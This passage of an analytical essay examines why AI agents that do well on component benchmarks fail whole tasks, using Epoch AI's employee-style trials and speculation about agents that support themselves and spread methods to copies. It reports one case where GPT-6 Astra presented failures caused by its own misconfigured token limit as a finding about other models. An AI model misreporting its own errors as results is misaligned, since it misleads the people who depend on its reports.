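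The gap is large but much smaller than it would be if the steps were independent. If every task had ten independent requirements and the agent met each 77.4% of the time, it would pass 7.7% of the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed six times as many, probably because its failures are concentrated in some tasks while it does others completely. Multiplying the success rates is a useful reminder that overall success can be much lower than success on the parts, but it predicts the size of the gap poorly, at least for work of this kind.

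Sun and colleagues' results from June, on an earlier version of the benchmark with 152 tasks, show how the gap changes with difficulty. These are for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the set-up with the highest overall pass rate at the time:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average score | Pass rate | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 64.7% | 38.1% | 43% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 36.0% | 22.7% | 17% |
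| Last-Exam | 38 | 11.2% | 0.0% | 11% |

On the easiest tier, the agent completed a good part of the work even when it failed. On the other two, it usually scored almost nothing when it failed. Failed gates, which can leave a lot of good work uncredited, explain some of those low scores but probably not all of them. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to missing professional knowledge. Many small slips would have produced mostly execution errors, so these failures look more like the result of one large obstacle near the start.

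### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has run the test that comes closest to hiring an agent as an employee. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six leading models 11 tasks based on the work of Epoch's staff: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research. Mantell and Stewart add that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

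The graders used the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

They also warn that 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements models meet may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

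A single error can spoil the rest of a project. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It may have analysed the data and written up the results well, but the finding came from a fault in its own set-up. Editing the report could not have fixed this, because the experiment needed to be run again.

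In November, Hong repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026).

GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. If it had the same chance on each of Epoch AI's 11 tasks, it would fail all of them only about once in 450 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests. Agents' Last Exam includes only tasks with checkable answers, which ruled out proposals such as "design a game with monsters". At Epoch AI, people judged whether a chart was clear and whether an experiment was worth running. An agent that lives on its earnings will have clients who apply both kinds of standard.

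Epoch AI's results also make agents look further from doing the job than they are, because the team removed a task once models could do it. Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task and partly automated the work. If the 11 tasks are the ones that were left, including the chart would have given Fable 5.1 one success in 12.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, similarly describes Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He finds that it often matches a human expert at computer work but still falls well behind in parts of many tasks. Because these gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, they are harder to describe and harder for an agent to catch before a client does.

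### Steps that component tests leave out

Multiplying component scores can't forecast success on the whole task if some steps have no score. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, say that current AI benchmarks focus mostly on parts of data science, so they built a set of 40 whole projects. Most recent models did well on the structured tasks, and results varied considerably across models. But even a test of whole projects doesn't score choosing the project or anything that happens after the agent hands it in.

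Four connecting steps are missing from most of the tests:

| Connecting step | What testers do in its place | What can go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Write the task | The agent does competent work that nobody needs |
| Finding customers | Supply the job | Good work goes unsold |
| Handing results from one step to the next | Prepare correct inputs for each step | Later steps lose information or build on an error |
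| Judging one's own work | Grade the result | The agent sends out bad work or stops too early |

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that most long tests end as soon as the agent reaches a set goal. They therefore can't show whether the agent tracks dependencies across hundreds of smaller tasks, recovers from unexpected failures or uses its own history to do better. A self-sustaining agent never reaches a final goal, because it has to find something else to do after every job. OpenLife's agents were weak at finding the next thing to do, and they all ended up living on an allowance.

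Finding customers is the least tested of the four steps, and the only real evidence on it comes from the trials, which are few and short.

Newer benchmarks test how agents pass results between steps. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent has to carry information across several programs and earlier records to produce a finished deliverable. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark's 108 workflows, Opus 5 leads with 44.3% when allowed up to 500 steps. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents a series of connected professional assignments, so that what they learn in one can help with the next. These tests still supply the goal and the customer, but they cover one reason an agent can score well on the parts and still do poorly on the whole.

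Testers also nearly always judge the work themselves, so the scores leave out the agent's own weak judgment of what is ready to send.

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of ten tested steps 99% of the time and at each of these four missing steps 50% of the time. The tested steps alone would suggest a 90% chance of success, but the chance of completing all fourteen steps is under 6%.

### Reasons to expect more from agents

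Component tests can also understate ability because testers use small budgets or weak scaffolds, and because the tests often fix both the method and what counts as success. A client who received only the MIDI file would ask for the printable score, and the agent might send it within minutes, but the agent scored zero on the benchmark.

Averages across many fields have the same effect. Agents' Last Exam covers 55 fields, and in June Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing test domains by share of GDP or from a list of occupations, because AI's impact is so uneven. They are interested in where frontier models are most valuable, but the point also applies here, because an agent trying to support itself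 would work only in its best field.

A persistent agent needs only one way to earn a living that works. If it tries twenty, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. But at $30 a try, trying all twenty would use up the $600 that each OpenLife agent started with. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent with no reputation will struggle to sell code, essays or T-shirts.

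Many copies can also try at once. If each agent had a 1% chance of supporting itself, a hundred independent agents would have a 63% chance of producing at least one that did. That agent would keep going and could pass on its methods to copies of itself. Whether any self-sustaining agent appears therefore depends on the group's chance of producing one, which can be high even if the typical agent goes broke.

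The trials so far can't rule out that some agents could cover their costs. Six agents in OpenLife and eight at Bottleneck Labs failed to do so, but if each had an independent 10% chance of success, all fourteen would still fail 23% of the time.

But copies of one model with one scaffold tend to fail in the same way, so a hundred of them may amount to only a few independent attempts. They also compete for the same buyers. And someone has to pay for the failures: starting a hundred agents with $600 each would cost $60,000, so a sponsor would probably have funded the first survivor. Launching many agents therefore helps most when they are cheap to start and have many different ways to earn.

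### Telling compounding from a single barrier

If the lag comes from failures compounding across the parts, general improvements in models will close it, perhaps within a year or two. If it comes from a single barrier, success on the whole will stay near zero until that barrier is overcome, even as the parts keep improving.

| Observation | If small failures compound | If one barrier blocks the chain |
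|---|---|---|
| Testers do one step for the agent | The whole rises slightly, from 11% to 13% with ten steps at 80% | Nothing changes, unless they pick the blocked step, and then the whole jumps |
| Where failed runs stop | At many different steps | Mostly at the same step |
| The agent tries again | It often gets further | It stops at the same place |
| Testers add more steps | Success falls a little with each one | Success collapses when the blocked step is added |
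| A better model comes out | The whole improves faster than the parts in relative terms | The parts improve and the whole doesn't |

Success on whole tasks can rise when a single type of failure goes away. Sobel (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* that the newer model passed 71% of attempts on 26 difficult coding tasks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, as mid-run terminal failures nearly vanished. If those failures account for the whole gain, they had been ending about a quarter of the runs that would otherwise have passed, and the older model's score understated how well it could code.

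Testing the effect of adding steps is easy, but it requires short and long tasks in the same environment. AutomationBench comes close to providing this. According to EvalScope's documentation page, *automation bench*, the benchmark has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated office services, plus an optional set of 200 tasks with one or two steps, reported separately. If a model passed 95% of two-step tasks, multiplying that rate over five pairs of steps would predict that it passes about 77% of ten-step tasks. A much lower result would suggest that the longer tasks need something the short ones don't, such as remembering a figure from one service to the next.

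The best evidence from the trials of self-support comes from cases where testers did some of the steps for the agents. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents bank, payment and email accounts, and they still earned nothing from customers. Identity checks may still matter, because an agent that faces two barriers gains nothing when testers remove only one. The AI Village agents, by contrast, had both an audience of interested viewers and people to help with accounts, and they took in some money.

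This pattern is more like a barrier than an accumulation of small failures. If small failures were the main problem, some of the agents with accounts should have made a few sales and lost money on the rest. Instead, most of them stopped at the same point, with something to sell but no buyers. A trial could separate the two barriers by giving some agents accounts, some a supply of willing customers, some both and some neither. Any shortfall that remained in the group with both would show the effect of the agents' own mistakes.
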